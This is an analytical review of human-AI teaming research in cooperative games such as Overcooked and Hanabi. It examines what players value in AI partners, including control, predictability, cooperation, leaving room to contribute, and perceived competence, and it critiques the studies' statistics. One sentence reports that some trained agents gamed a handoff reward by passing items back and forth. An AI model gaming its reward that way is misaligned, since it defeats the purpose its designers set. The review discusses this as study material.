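Players may have rated the controllable partner higher because they could choose one that suited them, rather than because they liked being in charge. Someone who enjoys delivering soup can choose a partner that fills the pots, while random settings may produce one that competes for the same job. The regression accounts for the average effect of each combination of settings, but not for how well it suits a particular player. Researchers could test this explanation by giving players a hidden partner with the settings they had chosen in an earlier round. If players still rated the controllable version higher, that would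 suggest they value control for its own sake.

### When the partner ignores its settings

Players who could see the settings also rated how well the agent followed them. McDonald and Gonzalez used this rating in a second regression, which compared the controllable version with the fixed one and left out the hidden version. The difference in predictability was now only 0.01 steps. Control still added 0.94 steps to effectiveness and 0.83 to enjoyment.

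An agent that seemed to ignore its settings got worse ratings, especially if the player had chosen them. The fixed agent's effectiveness rating fell by 0.55 steps for each step down in how well it seemed to follow its settings. The controllable agent's rating fell by 0.73 steps, a third more. The controllable agent's advantage therefore shrinks by 0.18 steps each time, so a control that often fails could be no better than none. The advantage would disappear if both agents were rated about five steps below average for following their settings (0.94 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.2), which is a quarter of the scale.

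However, these ratings are players' opinions of whether the agent followed its settings, not counts of what it did, so players may have rated it higher when they scored well. This halo effect could explain why the effect of an extra dish on rated effectiveness was 0.64 steps in this regression, about half of what it was in the first. Checking the game records could settle this, because they contain every onion the agent added and every soup it delivered.

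### Whether players gave up score for predictability

Most players were likely to choose the controllable partner for the final round, according to a model that adjusted for their earlier scores with each version. Players had money at stake in this choice, but it is not clear evidence that they enjoy control. A controllable partner can have any of the settings that a fixed one can, so players who cared only about the bonus would also choose it if they thought they could pick better settings than the program.

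McDonald and Gonzalez report that in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, players tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, although other settings had average scores as good or better. They see this as some indication that players valued predictability over the score. They reason that an agent with one main job has fewer options, so its next action is easier to guess.

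If an agent is equally likely to go for an onion or a dish, its choice has an entropy of 1 bit, the most uncertainty possible with two options. If it goes for an onion nine times out of ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. But players can also see the kitchen, so an agent that does both jobs may still be easy to predict if it always fills an empty pot and always serves a finished soup.

The choices in the other two kitchens don't directly support the claim. In Counter Circuit, players were split between having the agent only fill pots and encouraging it to do everything, and neither choice led to the highest score. In Forced Coordination, most players encouraged the agent to do everything, which makes sense because only the agent could do those jobs.

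Players might also have chosen one job for the agent because they wanted a clear division of labour, with the agent on onions and themselves on deliveries. This would make the agent more predictable, but it would also keep both cooks from walking to the same place to do the same job. A player might want that even if they could predict the agent perfectly.

Players may also not have known which settings scored best. They had only three rounds with the controllable agent in each kitchen, so they could try at most three of the nine combinations before the final round. Scores also depend on luck and practice, and players could not average them across many people as the researchers could, so they learned little from each round. In the kitchens where other settings scored only equally well, players did not have to give up any score.

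One simple test of these explanations would be to show players the average score for every combination before they choose. Those who had not known which settings were best should switch to them. Players who still chose to have the agent do one job would be giving up some of their bonus for another reason, which might be that they found such an agent more predictable. McDonald and Gonzalez could check this with their ratings, since their regression already adjusts for the settings, but they do not report the effect of each combination.

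### Following a fixed plan

Players can also get a predictable game if they follow a plan themselves. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) uses "human flexibility" to mean the range of strategies a person is willing to follow. One extreme is "specified orchestration", in which the person has a single plan and the agent knows it completely. In simulations of driving and robot movement, agents learned best under this arrangement.

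In their study with people, twenty players used a modified version of the cooking game with a helper agent under two conditions. In the "adaptive" condition, players could choose any available action and had to fit in with the helper. In the "rigid" condition, they received a plan, and the game highlighted each suggested action in red. The helper's plan was fixed too. Unlike the players in McDonald and Gonzalez's study, these players did not tell the agent how to work and, if anything, followed instructions themselves.

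Everyone completed the task with the plan. Without it, six players took a bowl from the passing station, which meant coordinating with the helper, and only two of them finished. All ten who got a bowl from the dispenser finished. Players took 93 seconds on average without the plan and 46 seconds with it. (The paper gives several other measures of time, some of them inconsistent, but they all favour the plan by at least 30 seconds.)

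Naturally, people are faster when the game shows them what to do next. The paper also describes the adaptive condition as the first treatment and does not mention varying the order. If everyone played the adaptive condition first, practice would have made the rigid condition easier.

The two conditions differed less in players' opinions than in their times. Players compared the conditions on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant "most" in the adaptive condition, 7 meant "most" in the rigid one and 4 meant no difference. The averages were 3.1 for overall mental demand, 3.05 for the effort of deciding what to do, 3.3 for the effort of predicting the helper and 3.35 for frustration. Judging by the reported spread of answers, only the first two differ significantly from 4.

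Bhambri and colleagues say that players felt they completed the task more efficiently with the plan, but their average answer to that question was 3.95, almost exactly neutral. The researchers did not ask players which condition they would choose to play again. The study therefore suggests that a fixed plan makes the game less demanding, but not that people prefer one.

### Leading and being led under load

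*Working Easier or Working Harder?* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether people under pressure want the agent to take charge, as they might if following a plan takes less effort. Its 27 participants played a game based on Overcooked. The agent gave the player tasks in the AI-led mode and carried out the player's instructions, such as "prepare beef", in the human-led mode. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a dated language model, to revise its strategy about every 19 seconds.

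Each person played four rounds of a little over three minutes. A button let them switch modes in the first two rounds. It did nothing in the last two, but the game still recorded when they pressed it. Zhang used these presses to estimate which mode people wanted. An eye tracker measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and players rated their own workload.

Players whose pupils indicated low effort favoured the AI-led mode 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.9% for those whose pupils indicated high effort. The difference was much smaller when players rated their own workload, at 32.5% for low and 25.0% for high. The study was designed on the opposite assumption, and matched players under high load with the AI-led mode. Zhang suggests that people hand over control when the game feels manageable and take it back when they are struggling.

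The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Zhang's tests treat about 79,600 moments in the game as separate observations, although they come from only 27 people. Zhang also calculated that differences between people accounted for 97% of the variation in average pupil-based load per round. The study therefore mostly compares people whose load was high throughout with people whose load was low throughout, and provides little evidence about what happens when one person's load rises.

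The cause could also run the other way. Players who liked to lead may have had a higher load because giving instructions is work. The two measures of load had a weak negative correlation (−0.28), so it is unclear which one reflects the pressure players felt. Scores differed by an average of 8.33 points between the two modes, which was not significant.

Some evidence from physical robots points in the opposite direction. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people had to remember sequences of colours and fetch bricks. Most preferred a robot that offered help without being asked, and they reported no significant loss of control. In a 2017 study, people had preferred to decide when the robot should help. The 2026 paper attributes the difference partly to the heavier mental and physical demands of its task.

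These results may be compatible with Zhang's. A robot that fetches a brick at the right moment does some of the work but leaves the person in charge, while the agent in Zhang's AI-led mode gave people instructions that they had to understand and carry out. Someone under pressure could easily want help with the work without wanting to be told what to do.

People may also choose to lead even when it means more work. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people shared a task with a robot and could tell it which parts to do, for example "Do the upper part of the tree". When they gave instructions, they completed an average of 8.7 activities themselves, compared with seven when the system divided the work equally. All but two participants still preferred giving instructions. They said doing so gave them more control and made the robot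 more predictable.

How much control people want may depend on how much attention that control takes. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a robot that herded other robots, much like a sheepdog. They could steer it directly, which was more precise but needed constant attention, or give it general commands. Fourteen people preferred general commands, which one described as "easier on the shepherd and harder on the sheepdog". The other ten preferred direct steering, including one who liked to have control "at all times".

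## Helpfulness and the player's own contribution

When players could choose the agent's settings, they often gave it one job and kept another for themselves. Most agents have no such settings, so players can contribute only if the agent leaves them some of the work.

An AI partner can be useful in at least three ways. It can raise the score by making soup as fast as possible. It can help the human player, for example by leaving a dish next to the pot just before the player needs it. It can also leave the player something worthwhile to do, such as serving the soups while the AI loads the onions. An AI partner that cooks and serves everything itself only raises the score, and the team might earn just as much if the AI left the serving to the player.

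Cooperation is optional in every standard kitchen except Forced Coordination, so an agent can usually take over. Biswas and colleagues argue that agents trained where cooperation is optional rarely learn to work together, because cooperation helps only if both cooks do their part.

In an invented example, two cooks make five soups if they work separately. They make seven if one passes onions across the counter and the other collects them, but only three if the onions go uncollected. If the partner collects the onions with probability $p$, passing them produces an average of $7p+3(1-p)$ soups, which is more than five only when $p$ is above one half. Two untrained agents almost never collect each other's onions, so both learn to work separately and may never find the better arrangement, which researchers call a shadowed equilibrium.

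### How to count cooperation

Biswas and colleagues introduced constructive interdependence to measure how much two cooks rely on each other. It occurs when one cook's action lets the other take an action that helps complete the task. The researchers describe the kitchen in STRIPS, a 1971 notation from research on automated planning, as a set of facts that are either true or false, such as "this counter is empty". Each action $a$ has a set of facts that must be true beforehand ($\text{pre}(a)$), a set that it makes true ($\text{add}(a)$), and a set that it makes false ($\text{del}(a)$).

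An interdependence is a pair of actions by different cooks. Cook $j$ acts at time $t$, cook $i$ acts $k$ steps later, and

$$\text{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

In words, what the giver's action makes true is something that the receiver's action needs. Biswas and colleagues use the example of an onion in Counter Circuit. Leaving out facts about what the cooks are holding, it works like this:

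| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player puts an onion on the counter | The counter is empty | The onion is on the counter | The counter is empty |
| The agent picks up the onion | The onion is on the counter | The counter is empty | The onion is on the counter |

The player's action makes true exactly what the agent's action needs, so the two form an interdependence. To be constructive, it must also meet two conditions:

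- It must be goal-reaching, which means that the object ends up as part of the completed task. Here, the onion has to go into a soup that the team delivers. If time runs out while the soup is still in the pot, the pair of actions does not count.
- It must be non-looping. The giver must not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. If the agent returns the onion to the counter and the player picks it up again, nobody has gained anything.

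The second condition rules out a trick learned by some of Sheng and Paleja's agents, which passed items back and forth to collect a reward for handoffs. If the agent never picks up the onion, the offer goes unused and there is no interdependence.

The measure ties every interdependence to an object, so an agent that steps aside for the player gets no credit. It may also miss a common division of work, where one cook fills a pot and the other serves the soup. The last onion only starts the cooking, and the soup becomes ready on its own 20 steps later, so on a strict reading the cook who loaded the onions did not make the soup available. The measure also counts handoffs that save no time. Two cooks in Cramped Room could pass every onion over a counter beside the pot and look very cooperative by this measure while making less soup.

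### How often agents used players' offers

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students aged 18 to 31, of whom five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Nearly two thirds of the 36 did not know the game. After a practice round, each played 16 one-minute rounds with agents trained by COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Some rounds were in Counter Circuit and the rest were in Forced Coordination. (The paper gives the goal as three soups in one place and one soup in another, but the best teams delivered six.)

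The next two tables show the average score and number of constructive interdependencies per round, and the share of players' offers that the agent did not take up. An offer is any action that could have set up an interdependence, such as putting an onion on a counter.

In Counter Circuit:

| Agent | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
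| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |

In Forced Coordination:

| Agent | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Score and constructive interdependence had a correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared about 66% of their variation in Forced Coordination and 4% in Counter Circuit.

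The kitchen's layout largely guarantees the high figure. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup. At 20 points a soup, the averages in the table work out to between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents, so counting them gives almost no information beyond the number of soups.

The count is more informative in Counter Circuit, where the averages range from 0.4 to 0.9 per soup. A team that passed every onion across the counter would have three per soup. Most soups therefore involved no handoff that the measure could detect, although the cooks may have shared a pot. Because the correlation is weak, a high score in this kitchen is little evidence of cooperation. When agents played with copies of themselves, COLE pairs and HSP pairs both averaged 120 points, but the COLE pairs had 10.2 constructive interdependencies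 and the HSP pairs had 1.8.

The share of unused offers probably overstates how often agents ignored people. Players also put things down to free their hands, for example to swap an onion for a dish, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some of their players preferred to work alone. Agents left nearly 40% of offers unused even in Forced Coordination, where they had to rely on what the player passed them, though some of those items may have been surplus or come too late. The gap between that figure and the 70% or more in Counter Circuit is better evidence that agents ignored people than the Counter Circuit figures alone.

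In a simulation, Biswas and colleagues paired each agent with a scripted cook, so the partner's plan was known. The cook put onions on the central counter, and the agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE left 89% of these offers unused and MEP 76%. HSP and FCP used none and delivered no soup, even though one cook can make soup alone in this kitchen. They may have been unable to work with a cook who behaved so differently from their training partners, which would be a more basic failure than not recognising an offer.

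### Whether players noticed

After each round, players rated six statements on a five-point scale. Two were about whether the agent cooperated: "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and "My partner attempted to work with me". In Counter Circuit, where agents left most offers unused, the average ratings were 3.33 and 3.31, slightly above the neutral point of 3. On average, then, players either did not notice that their partners were ignoring most of their offers or did not report it.

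Biswas and colleagues report that both averages are significantly above neutral ($p$ = 0.003 and 0.006), but they treat the 169 ratings as independent, although at most 36 people gave them. If each player gave five or six ratings, and ratings by the same player had a correlation of 0.3, the test statistic for the first statement would fall from 3.0 to about 2.0, which is borderline significant. A cautious reading is that players were neutral or mildly positive.

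Among the 24 players in a paired comparison, agents seemed more responsive in the Forced Coordination kitchen ($p$ = 0.035). This matches the game record, but an agent that has to collect onions from the player's counter will look responsive to almost anyone.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that ratings alone are not enough to evaluate cooperation. Players have only a minute with each partner and are busy with their own cooking, so they could easily miss what happens to an onion behind them. "Working with me" may also have a broader meaning for players than the formal definition. A player who fills one pot while the agent fills the other may reasonably feel that they are working together, and only an observer who expects them to pass onions across the counter would call that a failure.

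Comparing individual rounds would be a more direct check. If players notice when an agent takes up their offers, they should give better ratings after rounds in which it used more of them. Biswas and colleagues designed the questionnaire partly to find out whether the two measures agree, but they report only the averages. They also did not ask players which partner they preferred, so the study cannot show whether people want more interdependence. The interdependence measure can also be used as a training goal, and agents given a bonus for it became more interdependent in simulation.

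### When the agent takes the player's targets

There is better evidence that people object when a partner takes over something they were already doing. It comes from *Human–AI collaboration* (2026), in which Mayer, Karny and colleagues designed a game without handoffs to compare partners with known differences.

The player and an agent move around a circular arena and catch targets that drift across it. Each target is worth up to 15 points and disappears when either partner catches it. The player clicks on a target, and the game steers their avatar towards it. The aim is a high team score, but the screen also shows how many points each partner has earned.

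All five agents used the same planning program, which looks up to three targets ahead. The basic version, Ignorant, ignores what the player is doing. Omit avoids any target that the player has clicked on or will catch on the way. Each of the other three agents adds one change to Omit.

The study recruited 300 people through Prolific and analysed the 287 who gave complete answers. Each person played a three-minute round with each of two agents, out of five, with at most five targets on the screen, and another round with each with at most 15. Some players had the higher limit first. The agents changed colour when the limit changed, so players had no reason to think they were playing with the same two again. After each pair of rounds, players rated both agents, chose the one they preferred and explained why. The table shows how often they chose each agent. Its head-to-head figures come from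 an earlier version of the paper, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Collaboration*.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen overall, 5 targets | Chosen overall, 15 targets | Chosen over Omit, 5 targets | Chosen over Omit, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes the best targets, whatever the player is doing | 20% | 23% | 18% | 29% |
| Omit | Leaves the player's targets alone | 65% | 62% | – | – |
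| Divide | Also keeps to the half of the arena away from the player | 49% | 68% | 43% | 71% |
| Delay | Also pauses between targets for about as long as the player does | 50% | 54% | 23% | 35% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% | 56% | 16% |

Players rejected Ignorant about four times in five, even though its teams scored well. With five targets, teams with Ignorant had the highest average score, closely followed by teams with Omit. With 15 targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but the gap was too small to be evidence of a real difference. Ignorant earned more points than any other agent, while its human partners earned fewer than those of any other agent. It therefore kept the team score high partly by taking points that the player would otherwise have scored.

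Omit's single change did little or no harm to the team's performance, and most people preferred Omit. One player wrote that it "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

The results for Bottom-Feeder suggest that players also care how an agent holds back. With five targets, Bottom-Feeder was the most popular of the five agents because it left the valuable ones to the player. With 15, there were more valuable targets than the player could catch, so ignoring them wasted points, and only 16% chose Bottom-Feeder over Omit. In a kitchen, an agent may be doing the player a favour by leaving them the only finished soup to serve, but it is unhelpful if it leaves three waiting.

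### Steals and unequal scores

Mayer and colleagues then looked for measures that could predict individual choices. They used a form of the Bradley–Terry model in which the utility gap between two agents depends on how they differ on several measures. These included the player's score, the agent's score, the gap between those scores, and "steals", where the agent caught a target that the player had marked first.

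The evidence for each measure is a Bayes factor, which is roughly how many times better models that include the measure fit the data than models that leave it out. Mayer and colleagues count values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong. A negative weight in the table means players tended to reject agents with more of that quality. The figures come from the earlier version of Mayer and colleagues' paper.

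| Measure | Weight, 5 targets | Bayes factor, 5 targets | Weight, 15 targets | Bayes factor, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals | −0.75 | 8,102 | −0.20 | 2.5 |
| Gap between the two scores | −0.30 | 7.1 | −0.47 | 272 |
| Player's score | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Agent's score | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Players tended to reject agents that stole their targets, mainly when targets were scarce. They also tended to reject agents whose scores were far from their own, and they seemed to mind falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Mayer and colleagues interpret this as aversion to inequality and conclude that people want a partner that lets them contribute meaningfully.

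They also conclude that neither partner's score drove these choices, but a Bayes factor near 1 means only that the data are inconclusive. The measures also overlap, because the gap between the player's score $h$ and the agent's score $a$, $|h-a|$, equals $a-h$ whenever the agent is ahead. In those rounds, a player who dislikes inequality and one who wants more points for themselves would make the same choices. The model can distinguish these motives only from rounds in which the player was ahead.

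Comparing Delay with Omit is a cleaner test because they differ only in Delay's pauses. Mayer and colleagues added the pauses partly to bring the agent's performance closer to the player's, and with five targets people scored more with Delay than with any other agent. Only 23% of players preferred Delay to Omit, though most should have if equal scores mattered most to them. About 29 people compared each pair of agents, so the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 41%, but it is very likely below half. Players may have found the pauses sluggish.

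Players' sense of their own contribution was not a clear predictor either. They rated the statement "I contributed more to the team's performance", and the evidence that these ratings affected their choices was weak with either number of targets (Bayes factors of 2.7 and 1.6). This suggests that players were not simply looking for a partner they could outperform. They may still have wanted to contribute a fair share, because the statement is about doing more than the agent.

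The evidence that players dislike stealing is stronger because it does not depend on the regression. Omit differs from Ignorant only in leaving the player's targets alone, and players preferred it by 82% to 18% with five targets and 71% to 29% with 15. Stealing also widens the gap in scores, so this comparison cannot fully separate dislike of stealing from dislike of the wider gap. But the result for Delay suggests that narrowing the gap is not enough to make an agent popular.

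### Ratings predicted choices better than scores did

Mayer and colleagues fitted their model to 90% of the data and used it to predict the choices in the remaining 10%, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the model used players' ratings of the agents, it was right 84% of the time with five targets and 81% with 15. When it used the objective measures, such as scores and steals, it was right 62% of the time with either number of targets.

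The 62% is modest, because a simple rule would match it. Ignorant took part in four of the ten possible pairings and lost about 80% of its comparisons with five targets. Someone who always predicted that Ignorant would lose and guessed at random for every other pair would be right about 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% of the time. The objective measures may therefore have captured little beyond people's dislike of Ignorant.

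The ratings' success at predicting players' choices is also less surprising than it sounds. With 15 targets, the best predictor was whether the agent was fun to play with, which is close to asking which agent the player preferred. With five targets, the best predictors were whether the player and agent were a team and whether they had a similar playing style. Players rated the two agents side by side just before choosing between them, so some may have decided first and then rated their preferred agent higher.

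Mayer and colleagues recognised that the questionnaire could have drawn attention to teamwork and away from performance. Participants also received $5 whatever their score, so choosing a weaker partner didn't reduce their pay. They ran a second experiment because of these concerns, but the figures here all come from the first.

### What may be different in a kitchen

In Mayer and colleagues' game, players could always see both their own score and the agent's. The cooking game normally shows only the team's total. Players may have some idea of who is doing more, but individual contributions are hard to count because cooks usually share the work on a soup. If the player adds two onions and the agent adds the third and serves the soup, it is unclear how to divide the 20 points. Players' aversion to unequal scores could therefore be much weaker in the cooking game, or they could react instead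 to something more visible, such as who serves the soup.

Researchers could test this by displaying each cook's deliveries to half of the players. If the display made people less willing to play again with an agent that did most of the work, that would be evidence that the numbers themselves matter. Researchers could also run the reverse test by hiding the individual scores in the target game.

Steals probably have a closer equivalent in cooking games. A player may fetch a dish and walk to the pot, but the agent takes the soup first. The trip is wasted, as when an agent catches a target that the player was chasing. Omit could easily avoid steals because it had data on which target the player had clicked. A cooking agent has to infer the player's goal from their movements, so it will sometimes leave a soup for a player who did not want it.

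The biggest difference is that partners in the target game never need anything from each other. They do best by keeping out of each other's way, and with 15 targets the most popular agent was Divide, which stayed on the other side of the arena. A similar agent in Counter Circuit would work at its own pot and ignore any onions on the counter. By Biswas and colleagues' measure, it would hardly be cooperating. Mayer and colleagues' results support leaving the player room to contribute, but they provide no evidence that people want a partner that relies on them.

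### Who delivers the soup

A small study of the cooking game suggests that people may do more of the visible work when they can, even if it does not raise the score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents software for building games like Overcooked-AI and running them as online experiments. To demonstrate it, McDonald and Gonzalez had people play 20 rounds in Cramped Room with the same self-play agent. They recruited 29 players through Mechanical Turk and kept 23 after excluding those who were inactive or had left the page.

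The number of dishes these teams delivered did not change significantly over the 20 rounds, but the players delivered a growing share of them. The players seemed more inclined to serve soup than to put onions in the pot. In a separate group of 18 human pairs, scores rose steadily as the partners worked out how to share the kitchen.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that scores stayed flat because the agent could do most of the work alone. Two copies of it delivered about 7.5 dishes a round, far more than it did with people. Players probably improved with practice, but when they delivered a soup that the agent would otherwise have delivered, the team gained little.

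Deliveries are only part of the work. Each soup takes nine interactions, six for the onions and three to fetch a dish, fill it and serve it. A player who does only the last three for every soup makes all the deliveries but does one third of the interactions. The players' share of all the work may therefore have grown much less than their share of deliveries, or not at all if they loaded fewer onions. The game records could show which.

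Players may have wanted to contribute more, but there are other possible reasons for the change. They may have learned that the agent was reliable with onions and done the other tasks themselves, or found serving easier than competing with it for space at the pot. They also earned a bonus of three cents per dish delivered, so anyone who thought only their own deliveries counted had a reason to serve dishes before the agent could. Some may have thought they were working with another person, since the study showed them a simulated waiting room before the game.

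McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software and do not report whether players enjoyed the later rounds more. To find out whether people value serving the soup, researchers could let players choose between two versions of an agent, one that loads onions and leaves the serving to the player, and one that serves and leaves the onions to the player. If teams scored about the same with both, players' choices would show which job they prefer to do themselves.

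## Perceived competence and warmth

When an AI partner leaves the player to serve most of the soup, the player may think it is considerate, lazy or bad at the game. Both cooks share one score, so players have to judge the partner's ability from what they see it do. This perceived competence can differ a good deal from how well the partner actually plays.

In social psychology, competence and warmth are the two basic judgements people make about someone new. Competence is how well the person can carry out their intentions. Warmth concerns what those intentions are, particularly whether the person's goals and interests match one's own. In this sense, a strong chess opponent is competent but not warm, and a clumsy friend who wants to help is the opposite.

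Researchers have tested these ideas most directly in two other games, one about playing cards in the right order and one about collecting coins.

### When a good move looks like a mistake

In Counter Circuit, an agent may leave an onion on the central counter for the player to collect. A player who doesn't know this trick thinks the agent has abandoned the onion. If the player doesn't collect it, the plan fails, and the player has even more reason to blame the agent.

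This can be a reasonable conclusion from limited evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all partners are skilled. Skilled partners make a baffling move in one round out of 20, and unskilled ones in one round out of five. After one round with a baffling move, the chance that the partner is skilled is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.20}=0.2$$

After a second such round it falls to about 6%. The player wrongly assumes that skilled partners rarely do anything baffling, which may be true of people but not of an agent that learned the game without them.

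Questionnaires can fail to separate an agent's ability from players' familiarity with it. Sarkar and colleagues asked players whether the agent was better than them at the game and whether it always made reasonable actions. To answer the second question, a player has to work out the reasons for those actions. Consistency can make this easier, which may be why Li and colleagues found that players gave good ratings to an agent that always went the same way round the ring.

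### Two partners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which the team builds five piles, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card returns a token. The game ends early after three wrong plays, and the maximum score is 25.

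As in cooking games, both players share one score. But they take turns, so nobody can block a corridor or rush the other player. They also depend much more on understanding each other, because a hint is useful only if the partner sees why the player gave it.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed handwritten rules. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method meant to keep it from developing codes that only its training partners would understand. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

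Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly ($p$ = 0.71), but players favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions when they compared the two directly at the end. Among other things, they preferred it, trusted and understood it more, and rated it the better Hanabi player. They were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort. Comments suggested that Other-Play sometimes demanded little effort because players had given up on working with it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

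Some people preferred SmartBot even though they did far better with Other-Play. The three players who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Players had some idea of how well the team was doing, since their ratings of its play correlated with the score at about 0.28. Their ratings of the agent's play and of their own did not correlate significantly with the score. Players may therefore have known that a game had gone badly without being able to tell whose fault it was.

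Opinions of Other-Play also depended on experience. Siu and colleagues classed the 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 on a seven-point scale as experts, and the other ten as novices. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but experts rated Other-Play much worse than novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding.

The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner plays unpredictably. As evidence, they note that experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. However, the correlations between experience and score were 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, which are too close to show that experience mattered more with one agent than with the other. Experts may also have noticed real mistakes that novices missed.

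The study compared only two agents, so it cannot show that people generally prefer agents with handwritten rules to agents that learn. SmartBot's rules include conventions that human players commonly use. An agent that had learned the same conventions might have been just as popular.

### What predicted ratings in a larger study

To find out which kinds of behaviour people like, Siu and colleagues ran a larger Hanabi experiment, published in 2025, with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and then four with another, and the first game with each agent was practice. Players received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner that scored well.

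After the games with each agent, players rated six statements about teamwork, understanding, trust, predictability and future performance. The researchers added the answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. They compared this rating with the score and with ten properties they had measured in games between agents, without humans.

Some of these properties are scores with different partners. Others describe patterns in an agent's moves. One is the variety of its actions, measured by entropy:

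$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of turns on which the agent chooses action $x$, out of 20 possible actions. A higher $H$ means more varied actions. Another property, instantaneous coordination, is the amount that one player's move reveals about the other's next move:

$$IC=H(a^B_{t+1})-H(a^B_{t+1}\mid a^A_t)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about player B's next action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once A's current action is known. If B ignores A completely, the two are equal and $IC$ is 0.

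The researchers also counted three kinds of move that are easy to recognise as good or bad. Discarding a card the agent knows it could play is a "dominated" move, since playing the card would be better whatever the partner does. Playing a card it knows will fail is also dominated. Playing a card it knows will succeed is usually good.

One of the eight agents, RandomBot, chose its moves at random. The table shows each property's correlation with the teamwork rating, both including and excluding RandomBot.

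| Property | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human player | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents trained separately by the same method | – | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of action-and-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
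| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Using an action with the same meaning in every situation | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

RandomBot has a large effect on these results. Among the other seven AI partners, people tended to prefer those with more varied actions, but RandomBot hides this tendency because it had the most varied actions and the lowest teamwork ratings. It also makes knowingly playing unplayable cards seem to improve those ratings. RandomBot rarely did this, probably because it lost so early that it seldom knew which cards were unplayable.

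When RandomBot is excluded, the score with the human player accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.20, squared). A score 10 points higher, out of a possible 25, is associated with a teamwork rating about 2 points higher on the 35-point scale. Luck may partly explain why the correlation is so weak, since a sensible player would not blame the partner for a bad deck. But the score was on the screen and determined players' pay, so they had good reason to notice it.

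The other properties were not much better at predicting ratings. Variety of actions accounted for about 9% of the variation and instantaneous coordination for about 11%. The 11% figure comes from fitting a curve that rises and then falls, on the theory that an agent can respond too little or too much to its partner's last move. This curve is more flexible than the straight lines used for the other properties, so it has an advantage in the comparison.

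The evidence is also more limited than the 241 players suggest, because each property measured between agents has a single value per agent, leaving only seven values to compare without RandomBot. Agents that differ in one property usually differ in others too. Siu and colleagues tried to separate the effects with a joint analysis but found it unstable. These data therefore can't show whether people like varied actions or something else about the agents that varied them.

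The same problem affects the finding about bad discards. Siu and colleagues calculate that ratings fall by 9 points when an agent discards known playable cards on one more turn per hundred. The seven agents' rates of such discards differed by only half a turn per hundred, which corresponds to 4.5 points, so the 9-point figure is an extrapolation beyond the data.

Players could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable, which gives better evidence about bad moves. In 43% of the presses after a play, the agent had played a card that was certain to fail given the information it had. In 13% of the presses after a discard, it had discarded a card that was certain to be playable given that information. Both kinds of move were rare in games between agents, so they seem to have drawn far more complaints than their frequency would predict.

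But most complaints about plays and discards concerned moves that were not clearly wrong in this sense. Some may have been poor for other reasons, and some may have been good moves that the player did not understand. Siu and colleagues compare these to "Move 37" in the program AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be decisive. They suggest training agents to avoid moves that merely look bad, or telling people about them in advance. Avoiding such moves could lower the score if some of them are good.

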